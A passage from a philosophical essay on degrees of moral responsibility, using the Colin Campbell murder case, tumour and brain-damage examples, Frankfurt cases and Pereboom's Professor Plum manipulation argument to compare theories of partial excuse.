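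Incompatibilists have a good answer. The case shows that undetermined freedom isn't *sufficient* for full blame, but libertarians never claimed it was. The case leaves open whether undetermined freedom is *necessary*. Comparing Erdemović with the mercenary shows only that Erdemović is less to blame. If determinism is true and the incompatibilists are right, neither man deserves any blame in the basic sense, so there is no blame for the threat to reduce.

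Incompatibilists can also ask Hart the question about fairness that they ask Wallace. If it is unfair to blame a man because he would have been killed for refusing, it seems even more unfair to blame a man when the past had made refusing impossible. Compatibilists reply that whether a person has an opportunity depends on the situation they are in, not on the whole history of the universe. This is a natural way to use the word, but an incompatibilist will deny that an opportunity of that sort is enough to make blame fair. So the case refutes one argument for incompatibilism, that ordinary excuses already assume it, but does not affect the consequence argument or the sceptic's regress.

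Sceptics can still distinguish between the two men. Psychiatrists told the tribunal that Erdemović was not a danger to those around him, so on Pereboom's quarantine model there was little reason to lock him up. There would be more reason to detain the mercenary, who would presumably shoot again if he were paid again.

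## The killer with damaged self-control

In December 1984 Colin Campbell was driving home from a hockey match when he picked up Deirdre Sainsbury, a 29-year-old who was hitchhiking from London to Oxford. According to the usual account, which must have come from him, he stopped somewhere remote and tried to get her to have sex with him. She fought him off, hitting him in the eye, and he punched her in the throat. When she began to gurgle and bleed from the mouth, he panicked, strangled her and finally hit her across the throat with his hockey stick.

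In 1985 a jury rejected Campbell's plea that his victim had provoked him and convicted him of murder. His lawyers didn't plead diminished responsibility, the partial defence that Calocane later used, because their own expert couldn't support it. Campbell remembered the attack clearly, and it had gone on for a long time.

Two other doctors later reached a different view. According to the case summary *R v Campbell [1987] 84 Cr App R 255*, they said Campbell had frontal lobe damage that affected his judgment, his planning and his control of emotions and impulses. They said he also had almost continuous absence seizures, blanks lasting from a few seconds to half a minute, during which he would have had a very imperfect grasp of what was happening around him. The Court of Appeal heard this evidence in October 1996; the summary's 1987 citation is to the report of an earlier appeal about the judge's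 directions to the jury. According to the case note *Regina v Campbell*, Lord Bingham said that a plea of diminished responsibility "might well have succeeded at the trial". The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, and in January 1999 the prosecution accepted a plea of guilty to manslaughter.

If the doctors were right, it seems wrong to blame Campbell as much as a man with a healthy brain who did the same thing. Most people who lash out in a temper stop when they see what they have done, and the damage affected the abilities Campbell needed to stop. But it also seems wrong to excuse him completely. A man whose arm hits somebody during a convulsion hasn't done anything, whereas Campbell chose where to park, understood that he had hurt her badly, and responded by killing her. He could also hold down a job and play competitive sport, so his self-control didn't fail all the time.

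The real Campbell turned out to be a bad example of damaged self-control. BBC News' *Colin Campbell sentenced to life for Claire Woolterton 1981 murder* reports that police reopened the case in 2011 and found DNA matching his on tapings from the 17-year-old girl's body. A jury convicted him in 2013. In *Sentencing Remarks*, Spencer (2013) told Campbell that he had abducted her, smothered her until she was unconscious, cut her throat and mutilated her, and that he had mutilated Sainsbury too. If the prosecution had known this in 1999, it would never have accepted the manslaughter plea. One of the two doctors, Peter Fenwick, later wrote that two such similar crimes would "significantly weaken" the theory that epilepsy had played the central part. The judge also said that Campbell had given the psychiatrists a false picture of his personality and history. His epilepsy may have made him irritable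 and impulsive, but in the judge's view it hadn't made him a sexual predator.

So Campbell may have had real brain damage that did little to explain why he killed. The man the doctors described, whom I will call the 1996 Campbell, is still worth thinking about, even if he never existed.

### Partial excuse

The law was slow to make allowances for this kind of killer. In the seventeenth century the English judge Matthew Hale recognised "partial insanity", which might affect a person's reason on only some subjects or be a milder form of complete insanity, but he thought it excused nobody. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie disagreed, arguing in 1678 that since the law does not punish people who are completely mad, it should "by the rule of proportions" punish less severely those whose reason is only clouded.

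For a long time Scottish juries could act on this only by convicting the defendant and recommending mercy to the Crown. In 1867 a Scottish court tried Alexander Dingwall, a heavy drinker who had stabbed his wife to death. The judge, Lord Deas, told the jurors that they could treat Dingwall's state of mind as "an extenuating circumstance" even though it didn't amount to insanity, and convict him of culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter. In 1883 the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen suggested that juries should have a third verdict, guilty but with self-control diminished by insanity. Parliament didn't give England a defence of diminished responsibility until 1957, and then only for murder. Stephen Morse, an American law professor, has argued for a partial excuse that would apply to any crime.

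In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick expressed the rule of proportions as a formula. He proposed that the punishment a person deserves is r × H, where H measures how wrong the act was and r, a number between 0 and 1, measures how responsible the person was for it. Suppose a murder has an H of 100 and shoplifting an H of 1. If the 1996 Campbell has an r of 0.4, he deserves 40, while a shoplifter with no excuse deserves 1. People easily confuse justifications with excuses, and the formula also separates them, because a justification lowers H and an excuse lowers r.

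The formula assumes that someone half as responsible deserves exactly half as much, and it doesn't tell a court how to find r. A jury that heard the doctors in 1996 would still have needed to know what to measure.

### How much would have stopped him?

One natural idea is to measure how hard it would have been to make the killer stop. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore develops it in *Mechanical Choices* (2020). Moore is a compatibilist who thinks "he could have chosen otherwise" means "he would have chosen otherwise if he had wanted to badly enough". Whether the killer could have refrained then depends on how strong a desire to refrain we imagine him having. Lawyers sometimes ask whether the accused would have gone ahead with a policeman at his elbow. Hardly anyone would, so on that test nearly everyone could have refrained. At the other extreme, if the killer must have been able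 to choose differently given exactly the same past, then nobody could have refrained in a deterministic world.

Moore puts people on a scale between these extremes. The stronger the contrary desire needed to change someone's choice, the less able he was to choose otherwise and the less responsible he is. Moore adds a similar scale for how firmly a person sticks to his intentions, because some people choose well and then change their minds a minute later through illness or extreme youth. He accepts that the law has to draw a line on these scales, and that where it draws the line will be partly arbitrary.

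Moore doesn't think that everyone with a strong urge has an excuse. If someone does what he most wants to do, knowing that some of his other desires conflict with it, Moore holds him fully responsible. In Moore's view, a person might have an excuse only if he acts against his own strongest desire.

Justin Coates and Philip Swenson (2012) use a different measure in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that a person can be responsible if the process behind his act would have reacted to at least one good reason to do otherwise. They then imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia is depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both would have gone out for a million dollars, or if the building had caught fire, so both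 are responsible. But Thomas would also have responded to a weaker reason, such as the film being a little duller.

Coates and Swenson put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. One world is closer to ours than another if it differs from ours in fewer or less important respects. They measure how well a person reacts to reasons by how close the nearest world is in which the same mental process leads her to act on a good enough reason. The number of such worlds doesn't matter. Thomas's nearest one is close and Marcia's is far away, which is what they mean by saying that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia.

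Coates and Swenson add a second measure for how well a person recognises reasons. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop, and each would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera. So they react to reasons about equally well. But Alexandra understands fewer of the moral reasons against robbery and applies them less consistently, so Coates and Swenson think she is less to blame.

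Invented numbers can show how Moore's account would compare the 1996 Campbell with a hired killer. Suppose the hired killer's desire for his fee has a strength of 50 and his wish not to kill has a strength of 10. He does what he most wants, and a wish not to kill stronger than 50 would have stopped him. Campbell's urge to go on strangling his victim also has a strength of 50, but his wish not to kill her has a strength of 60. In a healthy brain that wish would stop him. The damage lets through only a third of its force, reducing it to 20, so he kills her against his own strongest desire. To stop him, the wish would have needed a strength of more than 150, three times what would have stopped the hired killer.

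Suppose that the hired killer would have driven away if he had seen a police car outside the flat, and that the possible world where this happens is 2 units from ours. Campbell would have stopped only if a passer-by had opened the car door and shouted at him, in a world 8 units away. Suppose also that there were 100 reasons not to kill, and that the hired killer could recognise 90 of them but Campbell, with his thoughts cutting out every minute, only 40. On Coates and Swenson's account, Campbell is less responsible because the world where he stops is further from ours and he could recognise fewer reasons.

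Both theories rank the two men as most people would, but neither gives Nozick the r he needs. The figures of 50 and 150 don't imply that Campbell is a third as responsible, just as 2 and 8 don't imply that he is a quarter as responsible.

### The intervener who does nothing

Alex Kaiserman thinks Moore is measuring the wrong thing. His objection adapts Frankfurt's example in which Black stands by in case Jones changes his mind. Suppose a neuroscientist wants the victim dead and is monitoring the hired killer's brain. If she detects a strong wish not to kill, she will stimulate his brain so that he chooses to kill anyway. He never has such a wish, so she does nothing, and he shoots the victim for the money.

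A wish with a strength of 51 would have stopped the killer before, but now no wish would be strong enough, so by Moore's measure he is less able to refrain than Campbell. Yet the neuroscientist did nothing, and the killer did exactly what he would have done if she hadn't been there. It's very hard to believe that her presence makes him any less to blame.

The reverse case is similar. Suppose a neuroscientist is watching Campbell and will instantly repair his frontal lobes if he shows any sign of wanting to stop more than he does now. A wish to stop with a strength of 61 would then be enough to stop him. But she never acts, and his brain is as damaged as before when he kills. Her readiness to cure him doesn't make him more to blame.

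Coates and Swenson anticipate this problem in a footnote. They say that only the chain of causes leading to the act matters when we judge how close a world is, so we should ignore anything outside that chain, such as an intervener who does nothing. On this rule the hired killer stays at 2 and Campbell at 8.

Moore can make a similar repair. He can keep the killer's brain as it actually was, without the neuroscientist's stimulation, and ask what would have happened if the killer had badly wanted to stop. Kaiserman replies with a case where the obstacle is inside the killer, a man with a compulsive disorder that lies dormant unless he tries to resist an urge. He kills for money, with no inner struggle, and the disorder plays no part. If he had tried to stop, it would have become active and made him kill. Moore's repair doesn't help here, because the disorder is part of the killer's brain. But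 the man acted just as any other hired killer does, and he seems just as much to blame.

This example is strange, but Spencer took a similar view of the real Campbell. Campbell's epilepsy might have made it harder for him to stop if he had wanted to, but that should do little to excuse him if he killed Sainsbury because he enjoyed it.

Coates and Swenson could say the dormant disorder is also cut off from the chain of causes. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the actual causes of the act to decide which possibilities count. Kaiserman thinks a theory of responsibility should simply start with those causes.

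### What share of the act came from reasons?

Kaiserman (2020) proposes in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will* that an act is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons in doing it. Kaiserman argues by analogy that several events can contribute different amounts to causing another event, just as several people can contribute different amounts to writing a book. On this view, someone is fully responsible for an act if reasons were its entire cause, and partly responsible if reasons were part of its cause.

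But two people may act for the same reason and still differ in how responsive they are to reasons. Alan and Betty both eat a slice of cake because they want some. Alan wouldn't have eaten it if it had been poisoned, but Betty can't connect her thoughts about food with anything else and would have eaten it anyway. Kaiserman borrows a solution from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, who points out that absences can be causes. The absence of poison was one cause of Alan's eating the cake, but not of Betty's. So when Kaiserman works out how responsible someone is, he counts the absence of reasons against the act as well as the reasons for it.

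The hired killer acts because of the fee and because there are no police around, so he is fully responsible. In the 1996 Campbell case, his panic at what he had done and the lack of anyone nearby might contribute 40 per cent (another invented figure), and the misfiring in his brain the other 60. Unlike the measures based on difficulty, this gives a fraction that could serve as Nozick's r. Kaiserman's account also handles the intervener well, because she causes nothing and so doesn't change anyone's share.

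The shares would be hard to determine in a real case. In 1996, the court could not have used any brain scan to establish whether epilepsy contributed 60 per cent or 6 per cent. Fenwick's later doubts came from the evidence about Campbell's other victim, not from new evidence about Campbell's brain.

A more theoretical worry concerns the absences. The absence of police seems to have helped cause the shooting, because the killer would have stopped if they had been there. But with the neuroscientist watching, he wouldn't have stopped, because she would have made him go on. If the absence therefore no longer counts as a cause, the killer's share falls, and the intervener makes a difference after all. Kaiserman needs a view of causation on which something can be a cause even if a backup would have produced the same result without it. Everybody needs such a view anyway, because if a second assassin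 was waiting to fire in case the first one missed, the first one's bullet still caused the death. So Kaiserman has a good reply, though it leaves his account only as clear as our understanding of causes.

The account also can't fully explain excuses. Kaiserman thinks that the most plausible version counts reasons as the agent sees them, given his own values and evidence. Calocane killed for what he took to be reasons, so he might get a high score. Kaiserman could say that Calocane was responsible for his act but not to blame for it, because of what the illness made him believe. A court would then need to consider a killer's beliefs as well as r.

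### The killer with a tumour

Kaiserman holds that no sort of cause is excusing in itself. If a man's crime goes back to his reading too much Nietzsche as a teenager, we can't infer from this how responsible he was, because the books may just have given him reasons that he later acted on. Kaiserman contrasts this with a patient, described by Japanese doctors in 1992, whose brain tumour caused incessant writing. The tumour is evidence that reasons played a smaller part in the writing than usual.

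Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and writer, thinks that this contrast is an illusion. In *Free Will* (2012) he describes five killers, whom Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, also discusses. Each of them shoots a young woman dead:

1. A four-year-old is playing with his father's gun, which was left loaded in a drawer.
2. A 12-year-old who has suffered constant abuse shoots her on purpose because she teased him.
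3. A 25-year-old who suffered constant abuse as a child shoots his girlfriend because she left him for another man.
4. A 25-year-old with wonderful parents shoots a stranger "just for the fun of it".
5. Another man does the same thing for the same reason, but a scan shows a tumour the size of a golf ball in his medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

Most people blame each of the first four more than the one before, and then blame the man with the tumour much less. Harris says we excuse him because the tumour lets us see why he did it. But the man who killed for fun without a tumour also had a brain that produced the act, and he didn't choose his brain either. Harris thinks the same is true of every killer, and that if we could see the workings of their brains in full detail, those workings would excuse them as much as a tumour would.

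Compatibilists reply that the tumour matters because of the damage it does, not because we can see it. A tumour of the same size at the back of the brain, where it affected only the man's eyesight, would be just as visible but wouldn't excuse him. Damage too fine for any scanner to detect could excuse a man who had lost his self-control because of it. The four-year-old is the least to blame of the five, and his brain is healthy. He has an excuse because he doesn't understand what a gun does.

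In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a real case that supports the reply. A 40-year-old schoolteacher had begun to collect child pornography and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had a large tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. He knew that what he was doing was wrong, but he couldn't restrain himself. The urges went away after surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew, and went away again after a second operation. Because the loss of control came and went with the tumour, the evidence that brain damage was responsible is far stronger than in Campbell's case. But this is only one patient, and many people with frontal damage never harm anyone.

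Harris doesn't say what his imaginary tumour did. If it destroyed the man's ability to restrain himself, compatibilists can excuse him without excusing the others. If it left that ability intact, they have no reason to excuse him because of the tumour, whatever its size. Harris can still ask why damage to this ability should excuse someone, when a person whose ability is healthy isn't excused even if the past guaranteed that he wouldn't use it. Incompatibilists ask Wallace the same question, and facts about tumours don't answer it. But Harris needs an argument about determinism to support this objection, and the scan doesn't provide one.

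In reply to Harris, the physicist Palmer represents a decision to shoot by a probability between 0 and 1, which the person's experience has set in advance. He suggests that killers have an excuse when immaturity or abuse has pushed this probability too close to 1. This can't be right as it stands, since the probability would also be close to 1 for a determined assassin, and nobody thinks his determination excuses him.

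### Finding decency hard because one is cruel

The assassin raises a problem for anyone who thinks that difficulty reduces blame. Refraining is hard for him because he is so keen to kill that neither a police car nor anything else short of an earthquake would stop him. On Coates and Swenson's measure, he might be 8 units from the nearest world in which he stops, the same distance as Campbell. But he is worse than an ordinary hired killer who would have driven away at the sight of a police car, and surely no less to blame.

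They consider a similar objection about racists who can't see any reason to treat people as equals. If a racist dulled her own moral sense by choosing to think hateful thoughts for years, they say, she is responsible for the result and gets little or no reduction in blame. If she grew up in a society that taught her nothing better, they accept that she is somewhat less to blame. The first answer may apply to the assassin if he hardened himself over several killings, but not if he was always like that.

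Dana Nelkin's *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) did much to start the recent debate about difficulty. On the fair-opportunity approach she shares with Brink, difficulty reduces blame by worsening a person's opportunity to do right. Doing right may be hard because it takes great effort or requires a great sacrifice, as it did for Erdemović.

Anna Hartford argues in *Difficulty & quality of will* (2022) that difficulty reduces blame only when it casts doubt on whether the person cared too little. Her example is missing a friend's piano recital. If a snowstorm has delayed all the trains, you may miss it and still care about your friend. But suppose the night is fine and going is a terrible effort because supporting your friends bores you. Going may well be harder for you than for other people, but that's no excuse, since the difficulty comes from the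 very lack of concern that your friend resents.

She also discusses an example from the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein. A dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her next softball game. Neither parent does what he asks. Both tasks are difficult, but the father knows how to do his and only has to make the effort, whereas the mother could try her hardest and still fail. So the father seems to be to blame and the mother doesn't.

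The 1996 Campbell is more like the mother, because his brain might have prevented him from controlling himself even if he had tried. The assassin is like the father, because he lacks only the willingness to stop. The two may be equally far from stopping, but that excuses only Campbell.

Some philosophers conclude that difficulty itself never matters and is only a rough guide to something else, such as how much a person cares. They are partly right, since someone who goes to the recital gladly hardly deserves less credit than someone who has to force himself. But in a case like Campbell's, effort can't just be a sign of concern. If he cared about Sainsbury's life as much as an ordinary person would and still failed to control himself, the damage explains why he failed.

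Hannah Tierney argued in 2019 that theories based on difficulty are incomplete because they leave out the quality of the reasons people act on. Two men with the same frontal damage may find it equally hard to stop. If one attacks in terror and the other because he enjoys the victim's fear, the second seems more to blame. Kaiserman would probably say that they are equally responsible but the second man's act is more wrong, so his H is higher, not his r. The total is about the same whichever number we change, and on either view a court can't settle how much to blame a killer by measuring his self-control alone.

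*Mental illness, exemption & moral exclusion* (Hartford and Stein, 2024) describes a sister and brother, Das and Zed, whose mother asks each of them to cross a dark field to fetch medicine for their sick little brother. Das is terrified of the dark and turns back. Zed isn't afraid, but he feels only irritation at his brother and doesn't go. Das can love her brother and still fail to fetch the medicine, so her fear reduces her blame. Zed's difficulty is that he doesn't care, so it doesn't reduce his blame in the same way, even if a personality disorder partly explains it.

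Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen, think this is unfair to Zed, who didn't choose his disorder any more than Das chose her fear. Hartford and Stein don't settle the dispute, but they point out that his family could excuse Das and still expect her to care about them. To excuse Zed, they would have to stop expecting this of him, at least in part, and treat him less as an equal.

Elsewhere Hartford distinguishes bad attitudes that make it difficult to do right from difficult circumstances that produce bad attitudes. She thinks only the circumstances can reduce blame, and only in some cases, because attitudes acquired this way may reveal little about the person. She has moral ignorance in mind, but the distinction seems to fit the schoolteacher with the tumour too. Even if he had stopped caring about his stepdaughter while he was ill, his indifference would have come and gone with the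 tumour, and it would be unfair to treat it as his considered view of her. It would be much harder to say this of a man who had been cruel since childhood, even if a scan showed that his frontal lobes had never developed properly. He would have no kinder past to contrast with his cruelty, and his victims would be right to think he meant what he did to them.

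## The device in the brain

The third gunman in the car park has a device in his brain which, unlike a tumour, is controlled by someone who wants the stranger dead. How much this affects his blame for the shooting depends on what the device does. It might move his arm and squeeze his finger against his will. It might implant a decision, so that he suddenly finds himself resolved to shoot without having thought about it. It might bias his reasoning, so that he thinks it over and concludes that he should shoot. Or it might do nothing, because its operator plans to switch it on only if the gunman seems about to back out.

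If the device moves his arm, the gunman hasn't done anything, so he isn't to blame. A device that stays idle seems to make no difference to how much he is to blame, and Frankfurt based one of the most influential arguments about moral responsibility on that thought.

### A device that does nothing

Fischer and Ravizza borrowed the story of Jones and Black from a paper that Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to shoot the stranger and will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Frankfurt left the method to the reader, who could imagine a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones wants the money and decides to shoot for that reason, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse him on that account, since he would have done the same thing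 without Black.

Frankfurt was attacking the principle of alternative possibilities, the claim that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Incompatibilists had long relied on it to argue that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything, because nobody could ever have done otherwise. Compatibilists had mostly replied that people can do otherwise in some sense even if determinism is true. If Frankfurt is right, compatibilists don't need to show this to defend moral responsibility.

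Frankfurt also explained why the principle seems so plausible. Whatever removes a person's alternatives usually also makes him act, as a hypnotist's command does. Black removes Jones's alternatives but plays no part in what Jones does. Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower rule, that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he couldn't have done otherwise. This rule doesn't excuse Jones, because he did it for the money.

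Libertarians, including Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, replied with a dilemma. Black can't intervene in time unless something warns him what Jones is about to decide. Suppose Black watches Jones's lip, because Jones has always bitten it before backing out of anything. If a still lip guarantees that Jones will decide to shoot, then his decision was already determined before he made it. Libertarians think nobody is responsible for such a decision, so Frankfurt can't simply assume that Jones is. If a still lip doesn't guarantee this, Jones could have refused to shoot without biting his lip. Black would have had no warning, so Jones could have done otherwise.

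John Martin Fischer answers that Frankfurt can accept the first possibility without assuming that Jones is responsible, because he only has to ask whether Black makes any difference. If Jones isn't responsible, the reason must be whatever settled his decision, since Black's readiness to intervene affected nothing. Fischer admits that determinism might still undermine responsibility in some other way, so compatibilists need further arguments. His reply seems right, and it has changed the debate. Pereboom, for example, agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, but thinks determinism rules out responsibility because the sources of a determined act lie beyond the agent's control.

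Others have redesigned the case so that Jones's choice is undetermined. In this version, he can't decide to refuse unless he first thinks seriously about the stranger's life. Whether he does so is up to him, and doing so wouldn't guarantee that he refuses. But if he starts to think about it, the device will immediately make him decide to shoot. Jones never thinks about the stranger's life and shoots for the money. The device did nothing, yet he couldn't have decided to refuse, because it would have intervened first.

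A libertarian can point out that Jones had one alternative, because he could have thought about the stranger. The device would then have taken over, and he wouldn't have been to blame for the shooting. In 1998 Michael Otsuka proposed replacing the old principle with one about avoidable blame, under which a person is to blame only if he could have behaved in a way that would have left him blameless. Jones meets this condition both here and in Frankfurt's original story. So Frankfurt's argument may refute the old principle but not Otsuka's. Still, it is odd to think that Jones is to blame partly because he could have let a machine take over his mind, when the reason seems to be that he killed someone for money.

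### Professor Plum

The best-known victim of a device that tilts reasoning is Pereboom's Professor Plum. In the version that De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance by optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to control particular neurons. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button, knowing that it will make him reason very selfishly and that this reasoning will certainly lead him to decide to kill a woman called White. He decides to kill her and does. If they had left him alone, he wouldn't have reasoned selfishly enough to do it.

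Pereboom designed the case so that Plum would pass the main compatibilist tests. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four:

- For Hume and Ayer, nothing constrains Plum, and he kills from desires that flow from his character at the time.
- For Frankfurt, Plum wants to kill White and wants that desire to move him.
- For Fischer and Ravizza, the process that produces the killing is moderately responsive to reasons, including moral ones.
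- For Wallace, Plum has the power to grasp moral reasons and to control his behaviour in the light of them.

Even so, Plum doesn't seem to deserve the blame that a hired killer deserves. Pereboom argues that this is because causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If he is right, determinism would excuse everybody, and he defends that conclusion with three further cases, each closer to ordinary life than the last.

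In Pereboom's first version of the case, from 2001, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment by radio. Several critics objected that this destroyed too much of Plum's agency. Kristin Demetriou, whose argument Matheson discusses, claimed that this Plum isn't an agent at all when he acts. Pereboom then changed the case so that the neuroscientists press a button once, which briefly makes Plum more selfish. He pointed out that ordinary events, such as hearing that the home team has lost, can also make people more selfish for a while, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents.

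The problem with this answer is that hardly anyone would excuse Plum if he had killed White in a bad mood after his team lost. The more the button's effect resembles that of a lost match, the less obvious it is that the button excuses him. The Swedish philosopher Sofia Jeppsson, who thinks Plum is responsible, has suggested that the new version may be too mild to produce the reaction Pereboom needs.

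Michael McKenna divided the compatibilist replies into two kinds. Philosophers who take the hard line say that Plum is responsible, just like an ordinary agent whose choices are determined. Those who take the soft line agree that he isn't responsible, or is less responsible, but say this is because he differs in some way from an ordinary determined agent.

### Did Plum decide anything?

Buckareff takes the soft line a long way. He argues that Plum not only lacks freedom but never decides to kill White at all.

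He starts from the common theory that a person acts intentionally when his beliefs, desires and intentions cause his behaviour in the right way. Donald Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the movement that would get him what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

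In 1979 Christopher Peacocke described a subtler case. A neurophysiologist can tell from a man's brain what he intends to do, and on one occasion she decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry out his intention. His body does just what he intended, because he intended it. Many philosophers nevertheless deny that the movement is his own intentional act, because it was up to the neurophysiologist whether it would happen. John Bishop thought this would be so even if she made it her policy always to carry out the man's intentions.

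Buckareff thinks that the same thing happens to Plum at an earlier stage. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists know this and interfere between that intention and its outcome to get the outcome they want. Plum starts the process, but they guide it, so the decision is theirs. Even if determinism is true, nobody interferes like this with ordinary people, so they make their own decisions and can be responsible for them.

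The two cases don't match exactly, because the neurophysiologist carries out what her victim already intends, whereas Plum had no intention of killing anyone before the neuroscientists intervened. Buckareff answers that the manipulator and the victim needn't have the same intention. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist steers her brain to make sure she gives to some famine charity, her gift still depends on the neuroscientist's will.

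He also doesn't think that everything artificial in the brain takes away agency. Suppose an injury damaged the part of Plum's brain that he needs for making decisions, and surgeons fitted a reliable device to do the same job. Plum could then make his own decisions again. The neuroscientists would be like this device if they had promised to help Plum do whatever he wanted, though they would then share responsibility for the killing. A computer that carried out the neuroscientists' plan would take away Plum's agency just as they do. The disappointed football fan's mood may change because his team lost, but nobody is using the loss to steer him to a particular decision.

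Buckareff's analogy fits Pereboom's first version better than the second. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the impulses herself, whereas the neuroscientists in the second version need only press the button, and Plum does the rest of the thinking. They still guarantee the result, but that can't be enough to make the decision theirs. In Blomberg's example, Stringer told Omar the truth about his lover's death so that Omar would take revenge. Even if Stringer had been certain that this would work, the decision to kill would have been Omar's. Buckareff can say that Omar responded to a fact, while the button interfered with Plum's way of responding to facts. That difference is real, but it concerns how the influence reached Plum, and it would remain if nobody had intended the influence.

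Suppose that Plum had walked through a stray electromagnetic field with the same effect as the button. Dwayne Moore points out in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (2024) that incompatibilists use such examples against soft-line replies that depend on a manipulator. On Buckareff's account, the field doesn't interfere with Plum's agency as the neuroscientists do, because no other person's will comes between his intention and his decision. But it would be strange to blame Plum for the murder if the field made him commit it and not if the button did.

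Plum also seems to do some things intentionally. After the button press he may buy a gun, arrange an alibi and drive to White's house, and he will be able to give reasons for what he did. Calocane's illness gave him his murderous intentions, but he still acted on them. Plum seems more like Calocane than like a man whose arm someone else is moving. Buckareff is more convincing about the device that implants a ready-made decision, because its victim hasn't considered any reasons and the decision comes over him like a reflex.

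### Plum's point of view

Jeppsson defended the hard line in 2020 by asking how the choice looks to the person making it. One of her examples is the Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, a hologram who knows that he follows a program and worries that he deserves no praise for saving a man's life. She thinks he does, and suspects that other viewers agree, because the show presents his choices from his point of view. The short description of Plum invites the opposite reaction, because it makes him look like a vending machine that produces a murder when the scientists press a button.

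In her fuller version of his story, Plum is White's heir and badly needs money now. He could smother White with a pillow and probably get away with it. Suppose he learns that scientists are manipulating him, though not what they will make him do. Knowing this can't help him choose, and he still has to weigh the money against White's life. If he concludes that any decision would be a sham and does nothing, he has in effect chosen to spare her, and that choice is as much the result of manipulation as killing her would have been.

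Jeppsson concludes Plum has reason to disregard the manipulation while deciding. She thinks other people should usually disregard it too, because normal dealings with people require us to see their options and reasons roughly as they do. Treating a colleague as a mechanism would be cold and demeaning. Once we look at Plum's choice from his point of view, she says, he no longer seems to lack responsibility.

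But deciding what to do is different from judging what someone did. Seybold, in *Why causal facts matter*, objects that a person isn't responsible if somebody else fully controls what he does. We can find out whether he was fully controlled only by looking at what caused his actions, so we have no obligation to ignore those causes.

A committed hard-liner can reject Seybold's condition because it rules out the possibility the hard-liner is defending. One of Moore's examples is harder to dismiss. Jenni, who desperately wants to be an actress, meets a casting agent who will give her a job only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips into her drink a pill that makes her slightly more desperate for the job, and she says yes. As far as Jenni can tell, she has weighed the offer and made a choice. Nobody who knew about the pill would say she had freely consented.

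Consent may require more than responsibility does. But suppose the agent had asked Jenni to lie to the police for him, and without the pill she would have refused. Most people would want to know about the pill before deciding how much to blame her, and she couldn't tell them about it.

Jeppsson has a partial answer, because she allows that a choice can be harder for one person than for another. She says we can appreciate the difficulties of someone with a harsh childhood by imagining his choices from the inside, without treating his past as an excuse in itself. Jenni's pill also makes it harder to refuse, but Jenni doesn't know this. So we can tell only by comparing her choice with the one she would have made without the pill, which means looking at what caused her choice.

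Moore goes further and compares Plum's view of himself to a hallucination. If the scientist stimulated Plum's brain so that he seemed to be strolling on a beach while he sat in a laboratory, we would trust the facts over his experience. This comparison proves less than Moore thinks. Plum is wrong about where his selfishness came from, but he is right that he wants the money and is about to kill a woman for it. Compatibilists think those facts matter most.

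### From the arm to the brain

Moore's other argument against the hard line begins with a device that everyone would agree excuses its victim. A mad scientist who wants White dead attaches it to Plum's arm. When she presses a button, his muscles contract and his arm rises and fires a gun. She then moves the device to the neurons in his brain that control his arm. The result is the same, and Plum is still not responsible. Finally, she moves it further back, to a part of his cortex where it also makes him reason selfishly and want White dead. According to Moore, she is still only stimulating part of Plum's body to make it kill, so he is no more to blame than before.

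She can also make that last move gradually, one neuron at a time. At one stage, Plum has a sudden intention to shoot that comes from nowhere. Later he has a desire to kill and selfish reasons for it, but no moral reasons occur to him. Later still, moral reasons do occur to him but are too weak to stop him. At the end, she also stimulates his brain so that he wants to be the kind of person who kills White. On Frankfurt's theory, Plum becomes responsible only at this last stage. Moore finds it incredible that one more electrical stimulation could turn a puppet into a murderer.

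The gradual version shows that hard-liners will struggle to say exactly when Plum becomes responsible. That doesn't mean he never does, just as some men are bald even though we can't say which lost hair made them so. If responsibility comes in degrees, it may increase gradually as more of Plum's own judgment goes into the killing. When the gadget is on his arm, Plum's opinion of White has no effect on whether she dies, whereas in Pereboom's case, where it acts on his cortex, he kills her because of what he thinks and wants. If the scientist directly fires the neurons that control Plum's arm while also giving him selfish thoughts, the thoughts don't cause the killing and Plum is blameless, but that is no longer Pereboom's case.

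Maria Sekatskaya had already built a sequence of cases that runs the other way. A colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he does it. Plum seems responsible, and he still seems responsible if the colleague is a neuroscientist in disguise, if the neuroscientist makes him hallucinate the conversation, or if she gives him a false memory of it. In the final case, the neuroscientist leaves out the conversation and simply produces the desire, and Sekatskaya concludes that Plum is responsible there too.

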